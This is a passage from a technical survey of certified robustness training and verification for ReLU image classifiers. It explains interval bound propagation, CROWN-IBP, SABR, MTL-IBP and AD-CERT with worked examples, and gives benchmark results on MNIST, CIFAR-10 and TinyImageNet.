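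A high percentage of stable neurons is also not enough if the network is large. At ε = 0.3, 52.5% of the neurons in Liu and colleagues' large MNIST network were stable, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for none of the 1,000 images. The network has 48,064 ReLU neurons, so about 23,000 were still unstable.

Tight bounds and stable neurons both matter, and Tsay separates their effects most clearly. The networks in this study approximate mathematical functions, mostly with two inputs, and the solver has to find the lowest output over the whole input range. Penalizing only the relaxation's error nearly removed that error at the training points but left the neurons unstable, so the solver still had to branch. Penalizing the width of each neuron's limits reduced the number of unstable neurons from 75 to between 32 and 43 in networks with three hidden layers, and most solving times on the simpler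 functions fell below a second. Without any penalty, solving the deepest networks exceeded the 30-minute time limit. Proving a classifier robust is a different task, because the solver only has to show that the minimum is positive.

### Stability across many changes to one image

A verifier sometimes has to prove robustness for thousands of related regions around the same image, such as one for each group of pixels that an attacker might replace. Proof sharing saves work by reusing part of an earlier proof. The verifier takes the intervals at a hidden layer and widens them as far as it can while still completing the proof through the remaining layers. The widened intervals form a template. If a later region's intervals at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can stop there. The template must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any region the template covers, so it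 becomes too loose to prove anything if different regions make different neurons unstable.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, recorded which neurons stayed stable in a given share of input regions. They generated 1,000 regions for each of 100 images per network by letting 1 to 30 random pixels vary. Each network had seven layers of 200 neurons and received ordinary training, adversarial training or one of four kinds of certified training.

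In most networks, few first-layer neurons stayed stable in nearly all the regions, while later layers were much more consistent. On MNIST, two certified training methods, SABR and TAPS, kept neurons stable across regions even in the first layer. With a third, CURE, the share of such neurons dropped when they had to be stable in almost every region. On CIFAR-10, ordinary and adversarial training also kept many early neurons stable across regions, but few regions fitted the template, because the intervals varied too much.

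Das and colleagues also list the share of few-pixel regions on CIFAR-10 that two relaxations could prove robust. For the network with ordinary training, intervals proved 13.0%, while DeepZ, which tracks how neurons depend on shared inputs, proved 54.3%. With adversarial training, the figures were 14.4% and 58.1%. With certified training against patch attacks, they were 98.9% and 97.6%. The networks differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but intervals were as effective as the tighter relaxation only with certified training.

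### When to prefer this to training on a bound

A stability penalty makes most sense for a network that already resists attacks but on which the verifier times out for many images. It works best with a small radius, spare capacity in the network and a verifier that can branch. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, sparsity, pruning and the penalty together lowered accuracy by half a point and removed nearly all the timeouts. Xiao and colleagues also expect the gain to carry over to other properties, because the solver has fewer cases to check for any property. Networks that approximate functions, as in Tsay's experiments, have no class margin to train on, so a penalty on the neurons is a natural choice.

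By 2018, training on a bound already gave higher certified accuracy on harder images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Xiao and colleagues list an earlier bound-training method with 68.28% accuracy and 53.89% certified accuracy, compared with 61.12% and 45.93% for their own method. The two approaches were close on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the best competing method certified 82.00% to their 80.68% but was 0.7 points less accurate on unaltered images. A stability penalty is unsuitable if the verifier has only enough compute for interval bounds, because neurons that are always on can leave the intervals as loose as before.

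## Training on interval bounds

Certified training minimises a loss computed from the verifier's bound, whereas stability penalties act on the network's neurons and improve the bound as a side effect.

### The certified loss

One step of certified training has four parts:

1. For each image in a small batch, bound the network's output over the region of radius ε. For every wrong class k, this gives a lower bound dₖ on the score of the true class minus the score of class k.
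2. Build pessimistic scores from these bounds, with 0 for the true class and −dₖ for each wrong class.
3. Put the pessimistic scores into cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which here equals ln(1 + Σ exp(−dₖ)).
4. Differentiate this loss through the whole bound calculation and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

Ordinary training uses the same formula with the actual score differences at the unaltered image. Step 4 needs no special solver because IBP and the backward method consist of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, which standard software can differentiate.

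The certified loss is an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the region. Cross-entropy grows when any score difference shrinks. At every point x′ of the region the true difference for class k is at least dₖ, so the loss at x′ is at most ln(1 + Σ exp(−dₖ)). This includes the worst point, which gives the inequality with which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define the method:

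highest loss in the region ≤ certified loss

Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss at a point that an attack finds. This loss is at most the highest loss in the region, so it can be low even when a counterexample exists elsewhere in the region. But if the certified loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, then every exp(−dₖ) is below 1, so every dₖ is positive and the calculation has proved the image robust.

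For the two-neuron example at ε = 1, with one wrong class, the loss depends heavily on the bound.

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the unaltered input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Triangle bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| IBP bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

With several wrong classes, the certified loss can exceed the true worst loss even if every dₖ is exact, because different classes may come closest at different points of the region.

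### From linear relaxations to intervals

In 2017, Wong and Kolter trained networks on a linear relaxation whose bounds, like Fast-Lin's, can be computed without a solver. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) explains that the triangle linear program is too slow for training. It cites measurements in which the program took 34 to 1,523 times as long as Fast-Lin, and training would also have to differentiate through the solver.

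Zhu and colleagues describe such a bound as a linear network with a second attacker inside it. In the example at ε = 1, Fast-Lin bounds each neuron between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, so each neuron returns half its input plus an offset between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses the network's input and both offsets. The margin is then 2.5 − x₁ minus the two offsets, and its lowest value is −0.5, when x₁ and both offsets are 1.

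This description also gives a way to measure looseness during training. Running the real network at x₁ = 1 gives a margin of 0.5, so the relaxed margin there is too low by 1. Zhu and colleagues add this gap to the loss as a penalty. A second penalty, which compares the neurons' values in the relaxed solution with their real values, worked better. Both penalties raised certified accuracy over the same training without them in every experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

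Linear relaxations still take a lot of computation at every training step. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a second network to help compute the bound, so that they didn't have to solve a new optimization problem for each image. They call this predictor-verifier training.

Their bound comes from multipliers. In the example, z₁ − x₁ − x₂ and z₂ − x₁ + x₂ are both zero for any real input, so adding

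λ₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) + λ₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂)

to the margin changes nothing. The verifier then lets x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂ vary independently within their intervals and takes the minimum. With both multipliers at 0, the result is −1.5, the IBP bound. With both at ½ it is −0.5, the triangle bound. With both at 1 it is −3.5, which is very loose but still valid.

Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one, so a second neural network, the verifier, can supply them. It receives the classifier's neuron values and the correct label and returns the multipliers in a single pass. Both networks train together on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a term that grows with the bound on the worst violation. Dvijotham and colleagues report the best certified results of the time on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. To their knowledge, their certified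 results on CIFAR-10 were the first nontrivial ones.

Gowal and colleagues introduced IBP training later the same year. It does not use the second network, and it corresponds to setting every multiplier to zero. The bound is much looser on an ordinary network, but it takes little compute, and no part of it has to be solved for or learned.

CROWN-IBP combines the two approaches. It uses intervals for the hidden neurons' limits and CROWN's backward method only for the final margin, so it needs one backward calculation instead of one for every layer. In the example this gives −0.5, because the intervals for the hidden neurons' inputs are exact. During training, a weight β shifts the bound from CROWN-IBP towards plain IBP:

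bound = β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound)

Any such average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. A later technique called loss fusion bounds the loss directly instead of each score difference, which reduces computation when there are many classes. But Kaulen and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 without it.

### Running the training

IBP training can easily fail if it starts at the full radius with standard random weights. A network that gives every class the same score for every input has intervals of zero width, so its certified loss with ten classes is ln 10, about 2.30. An untrained network's certified loss can start far above that, and training can then lower it quickly by shrinking all the weights.

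We can roughly estimate the certified loss for a network with n = 500 neurons per layer and weights with the commonly used standard deviation √(2/n). A linear layer multiplies an interval's radius by about 2√(n/π), and a ReLU halves the radius if the interval is centred on zero. Together they widen the intervals about 12.6 times per layer, so after six layers a radius of 8/255 has grown to more than 100,000, and the certified loss is about as large.

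A typical run therefore approaches the full problem in stages:

1. Choose starting weights that keep the intervals from widening with depth.
2. Warm up by training on the ordinary loss for one or more epochs (passes through the training set).
3. Ramp up by raising ε gradually from 0 to its final value. Over the same period, lower κ in the combined loss κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss).
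4. Continue at the full radius with smaller and smaller weight updates.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi et al.) proposes starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor in the calculation above exactly 1. It also adds batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch, and penalties for widening intervals and for an imbalance between neurons that are on and off. These changes allow a shorter ramp-up. If the intervals still explode, the certified loss will be in the thousands, or overflow, as soon as ε rises above zero. The penalties can also be too strong. When Kaulen and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, they improved the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy by giving the penalties less weight than earlier papers had.

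The original IBP method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs to train stably. The likely signs that ε is growing too fast are a sudden, lasting drop in accuracy on unaltered images and a certified loss that settles near 2.30 for 10 classes, or near 5.30 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. Both suggest that the network has stopped using its input. A moderate fall in accuracy is normal during ramp-up because the task is getting harder. For the same reason, certified accuracy at the current ε is misleading during ramp-up. The saved copy with the best certified score may be one trained at a tiny ε, so it is safer to compare saved copies only at the final ε.

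The weight κ can go wrong in both directions. If it falls too early, the network may never learn to classify well, and both accuracies stay low. If it stays too high, the ordinary loss keeps falling while the certified loss rises, and the result is an accurate network with few proofs. (Dvijotham and colleagues use the same letter for the weight of the certified term, so high and low trade places in their paper.)

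Later papers had dropped the gradual change in κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues tested this with an automatic search over all the settings, running 300 trials for each benchmark, and estimated how much of the variation in results each setting explained. For IBP, the starting and final values of κ mattered greatly on every benchmark. The best settings often kept more weight on the ordinary loss than earlier work had, with longer warm-up and ramp-up phases. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, training at a radius somewhat larger than the test radius also increased certified accuracy.

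Careful tuning changes the ranking of methods. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the search by Kaulen and colleagues raised CROWN-IBP's accuracy on unaltered images almost six points above the best published result. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the strongest guarantees among networks with higher accuracy on unaltered images, ahead of newer methods that combine bounds with attacks. However, they tuned on the test images, as much of the field does, and their results were worse when they tuned on separate images.

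### Why a looser bound can train a better network

The best final value of β in these experiments depended on the radius. On CIFAR-10, high values worked best at 2/255, so the tighter CROWN-IBP bound was still useful at the end of training. At 8/255, β had to end near zero, so the best version of CROWN-IBP was nearly plain IBP by the end.

Many researchers comparing whole methods have also found that training on IBP gives higher certified accuracy than training on tighter bounds, although a tighter bound proves more on any given network. They call this the paradox of certified training. Zhu and colleagues limit the claim to large ℓ∞ regions. They argue that linear relaxations are still worth using for other kinds of change, such as those bounded in the ℓ₂ norm, which limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel.

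One explanation is that more precise bounds produce harder optimisation problems, a finding that Mao, Müller and colleagues credit to Jovanović and colleagues. Jovanović's group points to continuity, which means that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss, and sensitivity, which is how strongly the loss reacts to such changes.

CROWN can fail on continuity even with two neurons. Take the margin 2.5 + a₁ − a₂ at ε = 1, and add a trainable constant s to the first neuron:

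a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + s)

The limits on this neuron's input are s − 2 and s + 2. CROWN gives the neuron's lower line a slope of 0 if s is just below zero and 1 if s is just above. CROWN's bound on the margin is 0.5 in the first case and s − 0.5 in the second, so it drops by 1 as s crosses zero. The IBP bound is 0.5 on both sides.

The jump makes gradient descent move s in the wrong direction. At s = 0.1, CROWN's bound is −0.4 and rises with s on this side of the jump, so gradient descent increases s. Lowering s to just below 0 would raise the bound to 0.5, but the gradient at s = 0.1 contains no information about the other side of the jump. A verifier that optimises the slope for each image, as α,β-CROWN does, would avoid this jump, but the optimisation would add computation to every training step.

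Sensitivity to the weights is a problem even where the loss is continuous. The upper line of an unstable neuron has slope u/(u − l), which depends on all the weights before it, and the backward method multiplies such slopes from layer to layer. One early weight can therefore affect the bound in many ways at once. In IBP, each layer only adds up weights multiplied by radii and replaces negative results with zero.

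Lee and colleagues offer a related explanation based on smoothness, or how gradually the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. If roughness is the problem, averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights should help, and in the example it does. With random shifts of up to 0.2 in either direction, the averaged CROWN bound at s = 0.1 improves when s falls, so gradient descent would now move the right way. But averaging requires many evaluations of the bound for each step, and it turns the jump into a steep slope without making the bound less dependent on early weights.

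In August 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still described IBP as the basis of all the leading methods, so smoothing had not made tight relaxations the standard choice. Smoothing may still help a tight relaxation on a particular network.

### How training tightens the intervals

Training with IBP works well because its bounds, though loose on ordinary networks, are much less loose on networks trained with it. Optimisation difficulties explain why training with tight bounds can work poorly, but not why IBP succeeds.

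To see how this happens in the example, make the weights on x₂ adjustable:

z₁ = x₁ + v·x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − v·x₂, with v between 0 and 1

The margin is still 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The original network has v = 1. The true minimum is 2.5 − 2ε for every v in this range, but the bounds change:

| v | True minimum at ε = 1 | Triangle bound, 2.5 − (2 + v)ε | IBP bound, 2.5 − 2(1 + v)ε |
|---|---|---|---|
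| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At v = 0 the margin is 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁), and IBP is exact. Reducing v to 0 lowers the certified loss from 1.70 to 0.47, but the true worst-case loss stays at 0.47, so training on the true worst case would give no reason to change v. Training on the triangle bound would favour a smaller v, as IBP does, but the triangle bound improves only half as fast as the IBP bound.

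Both hidden neurons are still unstable at v = 0, because each receives a value between −1 and 1. Certified training can therefore make bounds exact without stabilising any neurons. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about linear relaxations, so they designed penalties for looseness instead of for unstable neurons.

At v = 0 the network ignores x₂, as it did when a shift kept both neurons on. If x₂ helps to tell the classes apart, this change makes robustness easier to prove but the network less accurate.

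Mao, Müller and colleagues worked out when IBP is exact in networks of linear layers. Each path from an input to an output runs through one neuron in every layer, and its contribution is the product of the weights along it. With two layers, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have contributions of the same sign. In the example with both neurons on, the paths from x₁ to the margin both contribute −1, so they meet this condition. The paths from x₂ contribute −v and +v, so they violate it unless v = 0.

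The condition is very restrictive. In a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, the product of the two weight matrices is a d × d matrix. If the intervals are exact and no weight is zero, the signs of any three corners of a rectangle of entries in this matrix determine the sign of the fourth. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are therefore free, which for d = 100 is 199 out of 10,000. Making all the weights non-negative also satisfies the condition, but severely limits what the network can compute.

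IBP is usually not exact on real networks, so Mao, Müller and colleagues measure how close it comes. Their measure, propagation tightness, is the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, so a value of 1 means that IBP is exact. With both neurons on, the example's tightness is 1/(1 + v), which rises from 0.5 to 1 as v falls from 1 to 0.

Tightness is very low at the start of training. In a sum of d products with random signs, most contributions cancel, so the true radius grows roughly with √d while the IBP radius grows with d. For a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, the expected tightness is 0.056, which makes the intervals about 18 times too wide. With six such layers, it is below 0.0002. Shi and colleagues' starting weights stop the intervals from exploding but don't improve tightness, because scaling the weights changes both radii by the same factor.

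Mao, Müller and colleagues then prove that IBP training raises tightness in linear networks, assuming that all outputs are equally tight. The part of the gradient that comes from using intervals instead of the unaltered input never points towards lower tightness. For ReLU networks, they compute tightness from the neurons that are active for a given image, which is exact for a very small region around it. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the average error relative to an exact solver was below 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2% at twice that radius.

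The experiments on ReLU networks agree with the theory. IBP training raised tightness to almost 1. Training without intervals barely changed tightness and produced networks that were more accurate on ordinary inputs but less robust. This largely resolves the paradox, because the ranking of bounds from loose to tight applies to a fixed network, and IBP training produces a network on which the ranking hardly matters.

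But methods that run IBP on only part of the region, or mix its loss with an attack's, performed better than IBP on the whole region, even though they raised tightness less. Mao, Müller and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generally require high tightness. Making the intervals exact seems to remove more useful cancellation than is necessary for the proofs.

Wider layers make the intervals looser before training, but a trained network needs enough width, because squeezing the data into a few neurons makes box-shaped bounds imprecise even when the verifier computes the best possible box. In Mao, Müller and colleagues' experiments, widening the networks improved the best certified accuracy, while deepening them did not. However, Ladner and colleagues list a lower certified accuracy for a wider CNN-7 than for the standard one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (34.60% versus 35.49%), with about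 1.3% of images timing out on each.

### One architecture trained in three ways

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark that keeps the architecture fixed and varies the training. The developers of CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, trained networks with seven layers of 250 neurons on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used ordinary training, IBP training and set-based training, which bounds the outputs with more flexible sets than boxes. The benchmark has 180 problems on these nine networks, with about 30 seconds for each problem.

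Across all the tools that Ladner and colleagues list, 26 problems ended in a proof, 127 in a counterexample and 27 without an answer. The 26 proofs all fall on every third problem in the list. The benchmark has 60 specifications for its 180 problems, so the likeliest explanation is that the list runs each image through the three differently trained networks in turn. On that assumption, the results are:

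| Position in each group of three | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 57 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 39 | 21 |
| Third | 26 | 31 | 3 |

The results identify problems only by number, so they do not give the certified share for each training method. The third position is very unlikely to be ordinary training, but it could be either of the other two methods.

The contrast is largest in the first 60 problems. The tools proved all 20 problems in the third position. In the second position, they proved none, found one counterexample and left 19 undecided. In the first, they found 18 counterexamples and left two undecided. If the assumption about the order is right, each position corresponds to a different network, and the results differed this much even though all three networks have 1,750 hidden neurons. SuperSimple, which never splits, completed 21 of the benchmark's 26 proofs,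 so most of the proofs needed no search.

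## Combining attacks with bounds, and the results reached by 2026

Because IBP training removes more useful cancellation than is necessary for the proofs, the best methods since 2022 combine interval bounds with attacks. An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss and IBP can overestimate it, so combining them can give a closer estimate than either alone.

### Four losses for one input

In the two-neuron example at ε = 1, the true minimum margin is 0.5. A margin or bound m gives the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so four ways of training produce these losses:

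| Training | Margin or bound used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.5, if the attack finds the worst point | 0.474 |
| SABR, with a box of radius 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| MTL-IBP, with equal weights | 0.5 and −1.5 | 1.088 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.701 |

SABR stands for "small adversarial bounding regions". Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compute intervals only on a small box near the point that an attack finds:

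1. Run PGD over the whole region. In the example the margin is lowest along the edge x₁ = 1, so suppose the attack ends at (1, 0).
2. Set the radius of the small box to a fixed fraction λ of ε. With λ = 0.4 the radius is 0.4.
3. Move the attack point inwards until the box fits inside the region. The centre becomes (0.6, 0), so x₁ runs from 0.2 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4.
4. Run IBP on this box and train on the result. Each hidden neuron receives between −0.2 and 1.4, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3.

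For any λ the bound here is 0.5 − 2λ. Setting λ to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP.

Shrinking the box reduces the error more than proportionally. For example, if a neuron's input interval is centred on −1 with a radius of 3, the input interval is [−4, 2] and the output interval is [0, 2], which has a radius of 1. Halving the input radius to 1.5 shrinks the output interval to [0, 0.5], which has a radius of 0.25. Below an input radius of 1, the neuron is always off and the output interval has no width. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius whenever neurons receive negative inputs more often than positive ones, as they do in trained networks.

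MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, keeps the full region and averages the two losses:

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attack point)

With α = 0.5 this gives 1.088 in the example. An α of about 0.31 would give the same loss as the SABR box.

TAPS splits the network in two. It runs intervals through the first part, then attacks the second part from inside the resulting box, so that the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. The two-neuron network is too shallow to benefit. A deeper network that does benefit has three layers without ReLUs, each forming the sum and difference of its two inputs. The true output radius is 4ε, but intervals give 8ε. If intervals cover only the first layer, each value ranges over ±2ε. The other two layers together double their input, so an attack on them finds the correct 4ε. STAPS does the same but starts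 from SABR's small box.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published versions of SABR and MTL-IBP move even further from pure IBP. Mao and colleagues explain that SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU, and that MTL-IBP runs its attack over a region larger than ε.

### Why the final proof is still sound

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper limit on the true worst-case loss. Suppose the attack in the example starts at (−1, 0). Both neurons are off there, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. SABR then bounds a box around (−0.6, 0) and gets a loss of 0.12, although the true worst-case loss is 0.47. Unlike with IBP, a loss below ln 2 therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is robust at that image.

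After training, a complete verifier bounds the margin over the whole region from the finished weights, without using the training loss. So a poor training loss can produce a network that is fragile or hard to verify, but it can't produce a false proof.

### The methods under equal conditions

Papers on certified training have often compared their results with numbers copied from earlier papers, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retrained and tuned the main methods on CNN-7 in a single library. They fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and increased ℓ₁ regularisation until accuracy on training and validation images roughly matched. They used MN-BaB to verify all the networks.

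Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
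| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The benefit of adding attacks depends mainly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 8.4 percentage points higher than IBP's, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 11.3 points higher. At 8/255, its accuracy on unaltered images was still 5.8 points higher, but its certified accuracy was only 0.13 points higher, or 13 images out of 10,000.

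Part of the advantage that earlier papers reported for newer methods over IBP came from weak baselines. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's published certified error was 8% higher than that of the best newer methods, but 2.5% higher when the methods were compared under equal conditions.

The networks also fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks were certified on each MNIST image at ε = 0.3. None were certified on 452 of the 10,000 images, whereas there would be almost no such images if the networks failed independently. Each of the other 9,548 images (95.5%) was certified on at least one network, but the best single network reached 93.95% by itself. Some images seem to be hard for every current method, so switching methods will help with few of them.

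At small radii, the intervals loosened steadily as certified accuracy rose, and propagation tightness was close to zero for the best networks. At large radii, tightness was much higher, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Loosening the intervals therefore helps reliably only when the radius is small.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Comparing one network per method is still open to dispute, because settings such as α and λ trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network trained with that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

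They divided the 300 trials for each method and benchmark into three searches of 100, in which an optimiser chose new settings based on earlier results. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so during the search they counted only proofs from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They then ran α,β-CROWN on selected networks from the front, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

The table gives the two ends of each front, again as clean accuracy / certified accuracy in per cent.

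| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 to 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 to 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 to 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 to 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 to 49.73 / 34.78 | 32.38 / 20.71 to 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 to 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 to 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 to 40.61 / 28.86 |
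| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 to 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 to 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.80 / 30.45 to 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two smaller radii, SABR gave higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP gave higher certified accuracy. The difference in certified accuracy is clear on TinyImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, where the best networks are 0.12 points apart. Retraining with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences smaller than that.

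Tuning mattered as much as the choice of method. On TinyImageNet, SABR had reached 30.58% clean and 20.96% certified accuracy in *CTBENCH*, while one of the newly tuned SABR networks reached 40.61% and 28.86%. That gain is larger than most differences between methods in the earlier comparison.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen only slightly, from 34.97% with a 2021 version of IBP to 35.74% with the best network in the 2026 study. SABR and MTL-IBP beat the older methods only near the end of the combined front where certified accuracy is highest. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, all the methods gave similar results, and Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit there.

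The best settings for the two combined methods also depended strongly on the radius:

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, box size as a fraction of the region (λ) | 0.012 to 0.029 | 0.305 to 0.5 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| MTL-IBP, weight of the IBP loss (α) | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.216 to 0.5 | 0.001 |

At small radii, the IBP loss needs a weight of only about 0.001. The search covered values from 0.001 to 0.5, and several of the best settings are at one end of that range, so better ones may be outside it.

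The fast verifiers that guided the search may also be unreliable at radius 2/255. For the ten MTL-IBP networks verified at that radius, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking by complete verification, compared with 0.98 for MTL-IBP at 8/255. At the smaller radius, the search may therefore have discarded networks that a complete verifier would have ranked highly.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using a fifth of the training set as validation images, then tested the chosen networks on the usual test set. The fronts tuned on the test set were better than the new ones everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of the difference may come from training on fewer images, if the validation images were left out of training. Even so, these methods will probably reach somewhat lower accuracies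 on new data than those in the tables.

### Learning from a network that cannot be certified

A newer approach changes the adversarial half of the loss. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities of another (the teacher). Melis and colleagues use an adversarially trained teacher in their method AD-CERT, whose loss is

α · (IBP loss of the student) + (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x′)

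Here x is the unaltered image, x′ is a copy altered by an attack on the student, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher has the same architecture as the student, and its weights stay fixed.

Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, but the distillation loss is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 80% and the only other class 20%, the student's loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother, so it interferes less with the bound.

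All the teachers had a certified accuracy of roughly zero, based on ten images each. On TinyImageNet, the teacher had a clean accuracy of 46.78% and an attack accuracy of 33.16%. The student had a clean accuracy of 40.06%, an attack accuracy of 31.14% and a certified accuracy of 28.19%. The drop in clean accuracy from teacher to student was far larger on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 73.55% to 53.69%.

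The student has to be trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP loss and trained a student to match the teacher only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, attack accuracy at 2/255 fell from 72.41% to 30.72%. Matching the teacher on attacked images instead raised it slightly, to 73.62%.

How much AD-CERT improves on earlier methods is less certain. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on every benchmark, but they compare mainly with the *CTBENCH* figures. Those were obtained with the verifier MN-BaB and AD-CERT's with α,β-CROWN, so the change of verifier may explain some of the gain. They also report certified accuracy 5.4 points higher at 2/255 than CC-DIST, which distils a hidden layer instead of the class probabilities, but CC-DIST was run with settings chosen for AD-CERT. Against the published CC-DIST result, AD-CERT's lead is only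 0.48 points, and its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

These are the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks across the studies in this section, including a network from the 2026 verification competition:

| Data and ε | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Training | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.00% | 98.52% | IBP | Kaulen and colleagues |
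| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | MTL-IBP | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 53.69% | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67% | 39.75% | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues |

Melis and colleagues also list a higher result of 40.39% at 8/255 for SortNet, which replaces the usual ReLU layers with a design that limits how much a change in the input can change the output.

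### Why exact search is the bottleneck again

After pure IBP training, fast bounds are nearly exact, so the verifier has little left to search. The combined methods allow looser bounds, which makes the network more accurate and often more robust, but the verifier must then compensate by splitting.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with previously published settings and verified them with CROWN alone, without any splitting:

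| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved by CROWN alone | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

With fast bounds alone, the two older methods certify more than SABR and MTL-IBP. The original papers on SABR and MTL-IBP used complete verifiers and reported certified accuracies of 62.84% and 63.24%, so the verifiers' search adds roughly 13 to 17 points. The search adds much less at 8/255, where CROWN alone gave MTL-IBP a certified accuracy of 32.33%, compared with the published 35.44%.

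This search takes a lot of computing time. For the tuned networks at 2/255, verification averaged 7 seconds per image after IBP training, 47 after MTL-IBP and 52 after SABR. Tuning MTL-IBP, including all the training, took 237 hours, while verifying the ten selected networks took about 1,315 hours.

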